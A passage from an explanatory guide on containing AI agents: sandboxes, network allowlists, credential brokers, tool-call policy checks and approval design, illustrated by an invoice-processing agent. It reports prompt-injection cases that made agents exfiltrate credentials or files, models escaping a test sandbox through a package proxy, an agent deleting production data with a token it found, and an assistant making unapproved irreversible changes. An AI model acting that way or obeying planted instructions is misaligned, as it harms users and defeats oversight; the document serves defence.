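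A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's state, which may include its memory as well as its files. Restoring one can be much faster than installing everything again. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* also describes using snapshots to pause a long job and move it to another machine. In testing, the company could take a snapshot just before the agent opens a suspicious invoice, then rerun that step from the snapshot 50 times to see how often the agent goes wrong.

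But a snapshot preserves whatever was in the sandbox, including a tampered library or a password in memory. The company should therefore take its reusable snapshot before the sandbox has handled any outside material, and rebuild it when the libraries need security fixes. *Readie* found that snapshots from earlier runs often didn't suit later runs because the agents needed different packages. It therefore uses past sessions to choose a few snapshots that would serve the most requests.

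A pre-warmed pool also reduces the wait, by keeping unused sandboxes running until someone needs them. Whether it is worth paying for depends on the workload. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day, runs three scripts for each, and starts a fresh sandbox for every script, which takes one second. The delays add up to 20 minutes spread over the day, but nobody is waiting at a screen, so a pool would bring almost no benefit. It would be more useful before a release, when the company wants to run hundreds of test invoices at once.

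### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, in groups of one or more called pods. It works best with many interchangeable copies of a program, whereas an agent usually needs one workspace with its own identity and files. Engineers could already build such a workspace from existing parts, but managing thousands was cumbersome. Google announced the Agent Sandbox project in November 2025 to address this problem, and Kuo's *Agent Sandbox Subproject & Release v0.1.1* (2026) formally introduced it to Kubernetes developers the following February.

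Kubernetes' *Overview* describes the project's four main parts. A Sandbox is a single pod with a stable network name and optional persistent storage. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable design for a sandbox. A SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes running in advance, and a SandboxClaim takes one from the pool for a particular user or task. In Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, an administrator owns the template and users make only the claims. That division matters for the invoice agent because its harness can request a sandbox but shouldn't be able to choose a weaker design.

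Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but leaves isolation to software such as gVisor or Kata, which the template has to select. The simplest example in the documentation selects neither, so on a typical cluster its Sandbox would be an ordinary container. Kubernetes developers provide a cluster-wide policy that rejects any sandbox without gVisor, so administrators who adopt it don't have to rely on everyone remembering the setting.

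Time limits have a similar problem. The harness can set a shutdown time on an individual Sandbox or SandboxClaim, after which the system deletes the sandbox and its resources even if code is still running. Another option deletes a sandbox a certain time after its work finishes. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* explains that Kubernetes restarts a container whenever it exits unless the template specifies otherwise. With restarts on, the work never counts as finished, so the second option never deletes the sandbox, which can run indefinitely. The developers recommend turning restarts off for short scripts. The invoice agent's template should do that, and its harness should also set a shutdown time on each claim in case a script hangs.

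Starting a new pod takes about a second, according to Kubernetes, and a warm pool is meant to remove that delay. Google's managed version can hand out 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds, according to *Kubernetes Agent Sandbox*, an online guide that summarises the company's claims. The sustained rate is lower because the system has to replace the sandboxes it hands out. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* puts the limit for refilling a single pool at roughly 70 to 85 sandboxes a second. At that rate, replacing 300 sandboxes after a large test would take about four seconds, so an invoice agent is unlikely to reach the limit.

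Snapshots are also available, but the version described in Kubernetes' *Snapshots* works only with gVisor on Google's own Kubernetes service. The recommended setting restores a sandbox only from its own earlier snapshots. Administrators can instead prepare one sandbox and start every new sandbox in the pool from its snapshot. This is efficient, but a mistake in the original would appear in every copy.

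### Comparing the cloud offerings

Companies that don't want to assemble these parts can rent some or all of them. Google Cloud's managed version of Agent Sandbox comes with a warm pool and can suspend idle sandboxes, according to the company's announcement. The configuration in Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* marks gVisor, a memory limit and the removal of special privileges as required. The Agent Sandbox project's instructions for AKS, Microsoft's Kubernetes service, use Kata instead of gVisor. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker now also hosts its microVM sandboxes, with the same commands as the laptop version.

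The table compares these with other widely used options. It includes Codex CLI, which runs on the user's own machine, as a contrast to the cloud services. A dash marks a setting that the company should confirm with the provider before testing.

| Offering | Isolation | What can persist | Default outbound network | Who configures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Lambda and Fargate | Firecracker microVM | — | — | Amazon runs the microVMs |
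| Google GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor | Mounted disks, snapshots of files and memory | Blocked | Customer writes the template |
| Microsoft AKS with Agent Sandbox | Kata virtual machine | Mounted disks | Depends on the cluster's policy engine | Customer sets up the cluster and template |
| OpenAI Codex CLI | Operating-system restrictions | — | — | User, on their own machine |
| Docker Sandboxes | Virtual machine with its own kernel | Shared folders on the host | TCP blocked unless a policy allows it | User chooses the folders and policy |
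| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | Saved state between sessions | — | Developer, through code or commands |

The Microsoft row shows why a company should test a default before relying on it. The AKS example includes network rules, but Kubernetes developers warn that a cluster without a policy engine silently ignores them. The administrator has to choose an engine when creating the cluster. Otherwise, the sandbox still starts and its configuration file lists the restrictions, but its traffic isn't limited.

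For the invoice agent, the choice between gVisor and a microVM probably matters less than how the company sets up and maintains the sandbox. Either would put a separate kernel between the scripts and the host and start quickly enough. A company that already uses Google's or Microsoft's Kubernetes service could reasonably take the option its provider supports, as long as it uses a fresh sandbox for each invoice, keeps the isolation software up to date and prevents the harness from changing the template.

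## Limiting network access and credentials

Code in a well-isolated sandbox can still do harm through any open connection. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an exercise in which an employee received a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instructions came from the user, there was little to mark them as an attack. The company's engineers concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

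Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb that the software developer Simon Willison popularised and Meta later formalised. Serious harm usually requires an agent to combine three things in one session: material from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside world or change something. The invoice agent needs the first two because it reads strangers' emails and handles bank details, so the company has to concentrate on limiting what the agent can send and change.

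### Four levels of network access

The strictest option is to give the sandbox no network connection. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way by default in the cloud. *Agent approvals & security* describes a set-up phase that can download software, followed by an offline phase in which the agent works. Codex removes any secrets before the offline phase begins. An offline agent can run calculations, edit files and use whatever is in its image, but it can't install a missing package, look something up online or call a live service.

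Blocking network access can also change test results. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service for training coding agents. It reports that 11 of 500 reference solutions to programming problems got a different verdict when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, presumably because some of the tests needed a connection. A company that tests an agent offline should first check that a known correct answer still passes.

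A less strict option lets the agent use saved copies of outside material. By default, Codex's web search returns stored results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions on a page just before the agent reads it, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can redirect requests for software packages to internal copies or to a snapshot of the public store. Saved copies are enough for most research and programming, but not for anything that needs current information, a login or a change to an outside system. The invoice agent could use exchange rates that the company downloads each morning instead of a live currency converter.

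An agent that needs live services can use a filtering proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf and refuses any destination that isn't on its allowlist. GitHub (2025) provides a recommended allowlist for its Copilot coding agent, and customers can extend or decline it. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change so the reviewer knows that something was missing. The proxy can also restrict what the agent does at each destination. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how to allow only web requests meant for reading. This prevents ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send some data out in the address of a read request.

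The right length for an allowlist depends on the job. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, research and development agents can reach only three destinations: the model provider, a code host and a project tracker. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, the proxy allows 205 domains. Long lists are hard to review, but short ones block any work that depends on a service nobody anticipated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an outdated list may give an agent more access than intended.

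The loosest option allows every destination and records the traffic. It suits open-ended research, where nobody can list the useful sites in advance, but the log only helps after the fact. Anthropic's engineers point out that even then, a theft through a permitted service may look like any other successful request. The Beam report notes that unrestricted agents can also harm external systems through their behaviour or by sending too many requests. A company that needs open access should at least keep secrets and real data out of the sandbox and have someone watching who can stop the agent.

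A trial with harmless data can help a company replace open network access with an allowlist. Prasakis compared five sandbox products for coding agents and found that four could block traffic with an allowlist, but only Docker's showed which domain names the sandbox had looked up. Docker's product lists every domain the sandbox has contacted and lets the user allow or block each one during the run. Staff should still check why the agent contacted each domain, because an allowlist copied from a log would include any domains it contacted by mistake.

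### What an allowlisted destination permits

Anthropic learned from an outside report that its allowlist for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, left a way to steal users' files. The product has to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so the proxy let that traffic through, but it checked only where a request was going, not whose account it used. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service, even with the sandbox working as designed. Anthropic's engineers now think of each allowlist entry as granting every function available at that destination, and they changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

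OpenAI's optional preset allowlist for software development covers about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Programmers need many of them, but some let anyone open an account and store files. An agent that can upload to such a site can give data to a stranger without leaving the allowlist. A company can reduce the risk by allowing only certain accounts, paths or operations at each destination, which takes more work than listing domains.

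Internal services need the same scrutiny. Suppose the invoice agent's sandbox can reach only the company's package store, and the store downloads missing packages from the internet. The sandbox is then indirectly connected to the internet, and its safety depends on what the store will fetch, how well the store checks requests and how quickly staff fix its flaws. If the store can also reach the accounting system, an attacker who takes control of the store may be able to reach that system too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that internal OpenAI models escaped their test sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy.

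A safer package store would give sandboxes read-only access to packages that staff have approved. A separate process, which no sandbox can contact, would fetch new packages. The store would have no credentials for other company systems, and its outgoing traffic would go through a filter. Agents would have to wait for a person to approve each new package, which would slow down a coding agent but hardly affect one that checks invoices.

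The proxy is also part of the boundary and may be its weakest part. Anthropic's engineers report that the established isolation software in their products held up while their own allowlist proxy failed, and they recommend being wary of custom components. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment lists existing proxies, including Envoy and Squid. These still need careful configuration, but many more people have attacked and repaired them than any custom proxy.

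Encryption limits what a proxy can check. A simple proxy can read the destination name that a program supplies, but not the encrypted traffic it passes along. Anthropic's guide warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a different host from the one it names. A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. This works only if the sandbox trusts a certificate that the company controls, so the Beam developers installed one in the places where the operating system and common programming tools look for it. Because the stricter proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords, the company has to protect it.

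### Enforcing the rules inside and outside the sandbox

A setting inside the sandbox usually directs programs to the proxy. Some programs ignore this setting, according to Anthropic's guide, and hostile code can ignore it deliberately. The environment therefore also needs a rule that blocks any traffic that bypasses the proxy. In *Permission Denied*, a firewall rejects such traffic from the agent's user account, including from any programs the agent starts. For cloud deployments, Anthropic recommends putting the sandbox on a private network with no internet gateway and blocking all traffic except to the proxy with the cloud provider's firewall, which code can't change even if it takes over the whole sandbox.

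Some checks work better inside the sandbox. Anthropic put its corrected Cowork proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The request's origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. A company can use rules inside the sandbox for fine distinctions and rules outside it as a backstop. The outer rules can be crude, as long as the agent can't edit them.

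Beam also keeps its network policy separate from the isolation technology. Each sandbox has its own component that examines traffic and forwards only what the policy allows, whether the sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM. A shared service then makes the outside connections and logs them under each sandbox's name. A company can therefore switch sandbox types without rewriting its network rules, and can also trace a suspicious request to the run that made it.

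A company should check a sandbox's network limits rather than trust its label. Yan and colleagues checked six Amazon sandboxes that were labeled as having no outbound access, and all six could reach the internet. Only a modified version of the software that created sandboxes installed the block. The service now applies the label only when it also installs the blocking rules. Another check found that blocking outbound traffic didn't stop an unrelated workload from running commands inside the sandboxes. Each sandbox now requires its own token for incoming commands and accepts them only from approved machines. With both protections, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, which would make little difference for an invoice agent.

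### Names, addresses and cloud accounts

People write allowlists with names such as "api.example.com", but network traffic goes to numerical addresses. The domain name system translates names into addresses, and the address for a name can change at any time. The healthcare deployment had to keep updating its rules because large services rotate their addresses. Podala Narasimha recommends rules that update automatically when a name's address changes, but support varies between the big cloud providers. Google's Kubernetes service has such rules, with a limit of 50 addresses per name. Microsoft sells them as an add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod. Amazon's standard network software doesn't support them, so customers need other software or a proxy.

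An approved name can also resolve to an internal address, either by mistake or because an attacker controls the name. Codex's network proxy blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. OpenAI cautions that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the name may resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. The design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) prevents this by looking up the name once, rejecting private addresses and connecting only to the addresses it has checked. Lookups are also outgoing traffic, so it is better for the proxy to handle them than the sandbox. In the no-network container that Anthropic's guide describes, lookups fail inside the container, which can reach the outside only through a single channel to a proxy on the host.

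Cloud providers run an internal metadata service that gives each machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account. If the invoice agent's script could reach this service, it might obtain permissions that nobody meant to give the agent. The design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* blocks access to the service by default, and Amazon's sandboxes block it with the same rules that stop other outbound traffic. The healthcare deployment allows access only for agents that audit the company's own security.

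A separate cloud account for testing limits the damage if a credential leaks. Providers attach permissions to accounts, so an identity from the test account normally has no rights in the production account unless someone grants them. *Your agent will try to be helpful* (Coleman, 2026) describes what can happen without a firm separation. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a software start-up, when it found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the company's production data in nine seconds. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The hosting provider recovered the data two days later.

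A company that uses separate accounts also has to remove credentials from the places an agent can read. Separate accounts wouldn't have helped PocketOS if the token in the file belonged to the production account. An audit for *Caging the Agents* found 12 keys in the start-up files of the organisation's agents, where any script the agents ran could have read them.

### Credentials from issue to revocation

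The first step is to give each agent its own identity. The six agencies recommend unique cryptographic keys or certificates for every agent, and a registry that links each identity to an approved role. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running. Sharing a key between agents would cause the same problems as letting an agent use the accounts team's login.

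On a cloud platform, the agent can prove its identity without storing a permanent key. Podala Narasimha describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google each exchange a workload's Kubernetes identity for short-lived cloud credentials. He recommends that a central platform team control the link between the Kubernetes identity and the cloud identity. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own configuration might increase its permissions.

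It is less clear whether an agent should act under its own name or on behalf of a person. Anthropic's engineers expect a mixture of the two. Podala Narasimha proposes one in which a token names both the user and the agent, and a service permits only what both may do. The invoice agent then can't show a junior clerk an order that the clerk isn't allowed to see. This doesn't help when a supplier's email starts the task, because the supplier has no account in the company's systems. The agent's own permissions have to be narrow enough for that case.

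The next step is to issue a token for the task. The agencies advise replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only the resources and operations it needs. For the invoice agent, that could mean a token that reads one purchase order and creates one payment draft within ten minutes. A stolen copy would work for at most ten minutes, whereas a key that the company changes once a year could work for up to twelve months. But even a very short-lived token can be disastrous if it permits the wrong action. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, so narrow permissions would have mattered more there than an early expiry.

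The agent doesn't need to hold the token at all. A credential broker, like the proxy in Anthropic's managed agents, adds the secret outside the sandbox:

1. The agent sends a request without the secret, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The broker identifies the sandbox and checks the destination and the operation.
3. If the request is allowed, the broker inserts the real token and forwards it.
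4. The broker returns the service's response without the token.

Several published designs follow this pattern. InfoQ (2025) reports that the web version of Claude Code sends its requests to code repositories through a custom proxy. *Aegis OS* (2026) ties each broker to one agent and replaces the placeholder only if the request has an approved path and passes a check for sensitive data. Each sandbox must also present its own random token to the broker, so one agent can't use another's identity. The token is a secret inside the sandbox, but it doesn't work anywhere else.

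A broker makes a credential hard to steal, but an agent can still misuse it. If the invoice agent asks for a payment draft to a fraudster's account, the broker may add the token and send the request. The credential can also reach the sandbox by accident. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a design where a supervisor outside the sandbox opens every connection, notes that some services repeat parts of a request in their responses, including the credential. Binding the token to a cryptographic key held elsewhere reduces this risk because the token doesn't work without the key. The broker could also search responses for the credentials it has inserted.

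The last step is revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires. Claude Cowork gives each session a limited token that the company can revoke without logging the user out. Podala Narasimha's emergency procedure revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions, blocks its network traffic and shuts it down. Every action in this design goes through a checked channel, so revoking the identity stops the agent from acting even if its process keeps running. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a system with decoy files that no legitimate task should touch. If the agent opens one, the system automatically revokes its token and every token derived from it.

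Shared keys make it much harder to revoke one agent's access. If ten agents use the same key, cancelling it stops all ten, and staff may hesitate while they work out what else will break. With separate credentials, the company can stop an invoice agent on suspicion alone, without interrupting the other nine.

### The invoice agent's connections and credentials

The table shows example rules for testing the invoice agent. The last column lists harm that could still happen even if every rule works.

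| Part | Permitted connection | Credential and its location | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script sandbox | None | None | Wrong or tampered results |
| Harness | Model provider, through the proxy | Provider key, in the broker | Bank details in prompts reach the provider |
| Mail tool | Simulated mailbox | Token for one mailbox, in the broker | A reply reveals another supplier's prices |
| Accounting tool | Test copy of the accounting system | Ten-minute token to read an order and create a draft, in the broker | A draft to the wrong account |
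| Image builder | Internal package store | Read-only token, in the build system | A tampered package enters the image |

The image builder runs before the agent starts, so the scripts never need access to the package store. No part of the sandbox can reach the cloud metadata service or the production account.

The harness and the mail tool are the hardest to restrict. The harness has to send its prompts, and anything in them, to the model provider. Podala Narasimha treats this as a residual risk to manage through contracts and data rules, and advises giving the model less sensitive material. In production, the mail tool will have to email real suppliers. A list of permitted servers can't block leaks without also blocking useful replies, because both go through the same mail server. Pirch and colleagues therefore call for filters that also take the application into account, for example by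 checking who will receive a message. Few of the agents they examined in early 2026 had even basic network filters.

### Whether capable models should be offline by default

The agent's scripts can run without internet access, but researchers disagree about giving it to models that can hack. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which 420 scientists signed in October, Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues call on organisations that develop, deploy or test such models to keep them offline by default, as a starting point. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, according to The Canadian Press's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026).

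The signatories propose an international body to set standards for containment that allows more access, including internet connections, so that not every model has to stay offline forever. The body would also keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents involving failed containment, and the reports would eventually become public. The signatories urge caution mainly because researchers still have a limited ability to predict what a model will do, and they think the actions a system permits should reflect that uncertainty.

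One reason to give agents live internet access is realism, which is why the UK AI Security Institute connected the agents in its cyber evaluations. An offline test could underestimate what a model can do with current information and online tools. Defenders also need capable models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* argued that AI was already helping to fix long-standing weaknesses and that the time to strengthen defences was limited. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies signed the letter, including Anthropic and Google. The letter doesn't argue for online testing, but if it is right about the urgency, slow or restrictive access would hold defenders back.

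Much defensive work can still happen offline, where a model can look for flaws in a copy of a program and test its repairs. But it can't investigate a live service in the same way, and a copy may lack the faulty connection that matters. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far anyone can trust a filtered connection to contain a model that is good at finding flaws. The failures of Anthropic's allowlist and OpenAI's package proxy favour the scientists' default for high-risk tests. They suggest that whoever wants a connection should have to justify it, though they don't show that every filter will fail.

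A company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to follow the scientists' advice completely, because the harness has to communicate with that provider. Podala Narasimha notes that the large cloud platforms offer private connections to their hosted models, so this traffic doesn't need a public address on the allowlist. The company can then keep the invoice agent's scripts fully offline and route everything else through the proxy.

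## Checking and limiting tool calls

A proxy can confirm that a payment draft is going to the accounting system with a valid token, but it can't check whether the draft pays the right supplier unless someone has written a rule about what a proper draft contains. Such rules belong in a policy check, which is ordinary software that examines each tool call after the model requests it and before the call runs.

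### How the check works

In Podala Narasimha's design, every tool call passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway sends a policy engine the identity of the agent, the user it is acting for, the tool requested, and the arguments, which are values the model fills in, such as an amount or an account number. The engine checks the request against written rules and returns a decision, which the gateway enforces. The model has no part in the decision and can't edit the rules.

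The check might allow a draft that matches its purchase order, refuse one for an order that doesn't exist, or hold one with an unfamiliar bank account until a person reviews it. It can also change a call before passing it on, such as by limiting a request for a supplier's entire payment history to the last three months. The harness should report the change to the model, or the model may treat three months of payments as the full history.

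If no rule covers a call, the check should refuse it. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and SANS, a security training organisation, regard prompt instructions as suggestions and this "default-deny" approach as the real control. With default-deny, a forgotten case usually leads to a complaint instead of an incident. For example, Podala Narasimha's plan lets agents restart programs freely in development clusters and with approval in production, but his sample rules mention only production. The check would refuse a restart in development, and someone would probably notice and add the missing rule.

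A company still needs to check each tool call after approving an agent's general method. Pirch and colleagues explain that many agents use "skills", written descriptions of how to do a task. The agent can't execute a skill directly, so the model reads it and chooses tools as it goes. The same skill can therefore lead to different calls depending on the task, the model and the surrounding text. A company that has reviewed a skill for processing invoices still doesn't know which calls the agent will make.

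### Same tool, different bank account

Suppose the invoice agent requests two drafts. Both use the same tool, name the same supplier and order, and ask for €3,800. One has the bank account on file and the other has a fraudster's. A check that looks only at the tool's name would treat them identically, so the company also needs rules for the arguments. These are illustrative:

| Argument | Problem | Decision |
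|---|---|---|
| Order number | The supplier has no such open order | Refuse |
| Invoice number | A draft or payment already exists | Refuse |
| Amount | More than 2% above the order | Hold for approval |
| Bank account | Differs from the supplier record | Hold until someone phones the supplier |

The €4,180 invoice would fail the last two rules, because it is 10% above the order and has a new account.

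The check must use values from the accounting system for comparison. If it took the "correct" account number from the email thread, the fraudster could supply both of the numbers being compared. For the same reason, whoever phones the supplier should use the phone number in the supplier record, not the one on the invoice.

A simpler design removes the bank account field from the tool. The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and the accounting system fills in the account on file. Hidden instructions can't redirect the draft to another account because the tool has no field for one. When suppliers change banks, staff can update the account on file.

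Free text is harder to check. A draft may include a comment for the approver, and a hijacked agent could use it to claim falsely that someone has already confirmed the new account by phone. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks that infrastructure can't remove. The approval screen can at least show the results of the fixed checks first and mark the comment as unverified text from the agent.

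### Kubernetes rules against deleting workloads

Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The ordinary permission system controls which kinds of object an account can read, change or delete. If it lets an agent change how many copies of a program run, it can't stop the agent from setting that number to zero, which would shut the program down. A second Kubernetes mechanism, admission control, examines the contents of a request before the cluster accepts it.

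His sample admission policy bars agents from deleting workloads (the programs a cluster runs) or scaling them to zero. It also stops agents from changing workloads in the parts of the cluster that hold the control system or the agents themselves. An agent that tries to delete something gets a message telling it to propose the change for review instead. The cluster records each violation, and rejects any request for which the policy can't run properly.

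To show how the layers work together, he imagines an attacker who controls one program in a payments cluster. The attacker uses a log entry to tell any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If the agent follows the instruction, the gateway blocks the call. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster blocks the call. The cluster's rule also applies if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. The gateway is still useful because it has more information about the user and the session.

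A company that copies these rules should check what they cover. The sample policy names only two types of workload, so an agent with broad permissions could still delete others, such as scheduled jobs. An agent could also cut a program from 50 copies to one, which the rules allow but which might cause an outage. The sample also applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster. In the full design, separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the changes, so the policy has to cover their accounts too, as that design specifies, or it would miss most changes an agent makes. Podala Narasimha describes the rules as illustrative and reports no measurements. Before relying on them, the company could send a harmless deletion request from each account and confirm that the cluster refuses it.

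### Narrow tools and proposed changes

Rules for arguments work best when a tool does one thing. A request to draft a payment has a few fields, each with a clear meaning. A shell runs any command the model writes, so checking its argument requires predicting what arbitrary text will do. Rombaut found that 13 coding agents had between 0 and 37 tools each, but every agent that gave the model autonomy let it read, search, edit and execute code. Specialised tools provide little protection if the agent also has a tool that can run anything. The invoice agent's scripts therefore run only in the offline sandbox, and the agent uses separate, narrow tools for mail and accounting.

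The allowlist should specify each tool's version as well as its name. The model reads a tool's description to decide how to use it, so an attacker who can change the description can add hidden instructions. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a fingerprint of each approved description and quarantines the tool's server if the description changes. It also rejects tools whose names could be confused with existing ones.

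He sorts tools by whether they observe, propose or act. Observing tools only read, so they can run without approval. Proposing tools can too, because a person reviews the result before it takes effect. In production, acting tools need approval, and agents can't delete anything. He recommends a proposing alternative for every acting tool. In software development, this is usually a pull request, a proposed change that a person can inspect and merge, with a history that makes it easier to reverse. A payment draft has a similar role in accounting.

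A dry run calculates what a change would do without making it. The approver can then see the values before and after, which are much easier to judge than a tool call. But an agent could get approval for one action and then request a different one, or the situation could change while approval is pending. Podala Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to the exact tool and arguments and gives it an expiry time. If someone approves a draft to the account on file, the agent can't use that approval for a different account.

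Some limits must cover many calls together. With a ceiling of €5,000 per draft and 400 invoices a day (both illustrative), the agent could draft payments worth €2 million in a day without breaking the rule. The company would also need a limit on the daily total, and perhaps one for each supplier. Podala Narasimha also recommends budgets for tool calls, changes, model use and spending.

His design includes a "circuit breaker" that stops the agent and alerts a person after repeated refusals, repeated failures to fix the same thing, or a change that doesn't help. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program uses. He considers runaway loops like this the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker.

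### What rollback can't undo

A checkpoint is a saved state that the company can restore if something goes wrong. It works well for files, a copied ledger or an agent's stored notes, as long as it includes everything the agent changed. Podala Narasimha recommends having a way to restore an agent's memory to an earlier point, so that staff can remove malicious content the agent has stored.

Rollback can't unsend an email that a supplier has read, take back a confidential price that someone has seen, or recover a payment that has left the bank. Restoring the ledger after such a payment could make matters worse, because the invoice would appear unpaid and the agent might draft the payment again.

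The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case in which an AI assistant using a gym's booking system made unapproved changes to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which helped its user, but the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Restoring a checkpoint on the user's own computer wouldn't have undone the removal, because the waiting list belonged to the gym.

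The company should therefore require approval before any step it can't reverse. It can also delay a step briefly so that it can still be cancelled, for example by holding the invoice agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay only helps if a person or some other check reviews the emails in that time.

### People, fixed rules and a second model

Fixed rules are fast and consistent, but they can't judge whether a permitted action is sensible. A person can phone the supplier or notice that an invoice looks odd. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that the six agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. But people are slow, and they may stop paying attention if they have to approve too much.

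The best figures on how users respond to approval requests come from coding agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", where users stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

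The website Hyrax reports on a test in which Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue only partly explains why testers missed dangerous commands, since even fresh testers missed about five in six. Fewer prompts would help, but approval would still be unreliable if people can't recognise the danger in what they see. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts. This is plausible, but people may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

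Accountants reviewing payments might do better or worse than programmers reviewing commands. Either way, the invoice agent's approval screen should show "the bank account differs from the one on file" instead of the raw call. The company should also avoid asking for routine approvals that nobody reads. If the accounts team has to approve 400 drafts a day, the screen could group the ones that passed every check and show the few exceptions separately.

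The classifier is part of Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews most actions and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic made this the default for several plans in August 2026, after finding that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The company was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers' agents run longer without interruption. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that a buyer shouldn't assume a person is the safer reviewer.

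The classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands. A human reviewer who caught 13.6% of those would stop about 16 and let the other 100 through. This assumes that people would do as well on the commands the classifier missed as on the rest, which may be optimistic. Rules and isolation that don't depend on anyone's judgement would probably add more protection than review by a tired person.

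Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or the model has too little information about the environment. It may also block harmless actions. If the agent keeps attempting something the classifier blocks, the harness eventually prompts the user. When Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026, it still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment.

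For the invoice agent, a fixed rule is better for comparing bank accounts, because they either match or don't. A second model would be more useful for reading outgoing emails, where it could notice that a reply reveals another supplier's prices. The company should give that model the proposed reply and trusted records but leave out the supplier's original message where possible, because hidden instructions in it might mislead both models. A person can then handle the remaining cases that need outside information or involve a lot of money.

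### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Isolation can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The agent could work freely within set limits, so it didn't have to ask about each command. At that rate, a session that would otherwise have had 100 prompts would have 16, well short of the 50 after which the testers blocked very little. The 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

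Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find this too much work can turn off all permission prompts, but the engineers consider that unsafe in most situations.

A buyer needs to know which tool calls a product's sandbox covers. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only commands run through Bash, a common shell. The agent's file tools still run directly on the user's machine, as do hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) and MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which connect the agent to outside tools. To restrict these too, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

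The protection can also depend on the installation. On Linux, Anthropic lists an optional filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The sandbox can be on without this filter, so a company that wants the protection should check that every machine has it.

OpenAI's Codex CLI combines policy rules, review by a model and a sandbox. The cloud version of Codex works offline by default, so a mistaken approval there has fewer ways to cause harm outside the sandbox. Under OpenAI's principles for enterprise agents, untrusted content must not be able to authorise an important action by itself. For the invoice agent, this means an email can prompt a request to change a bank account but can't count as approval for the change.

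### Whether better models could solve the problem

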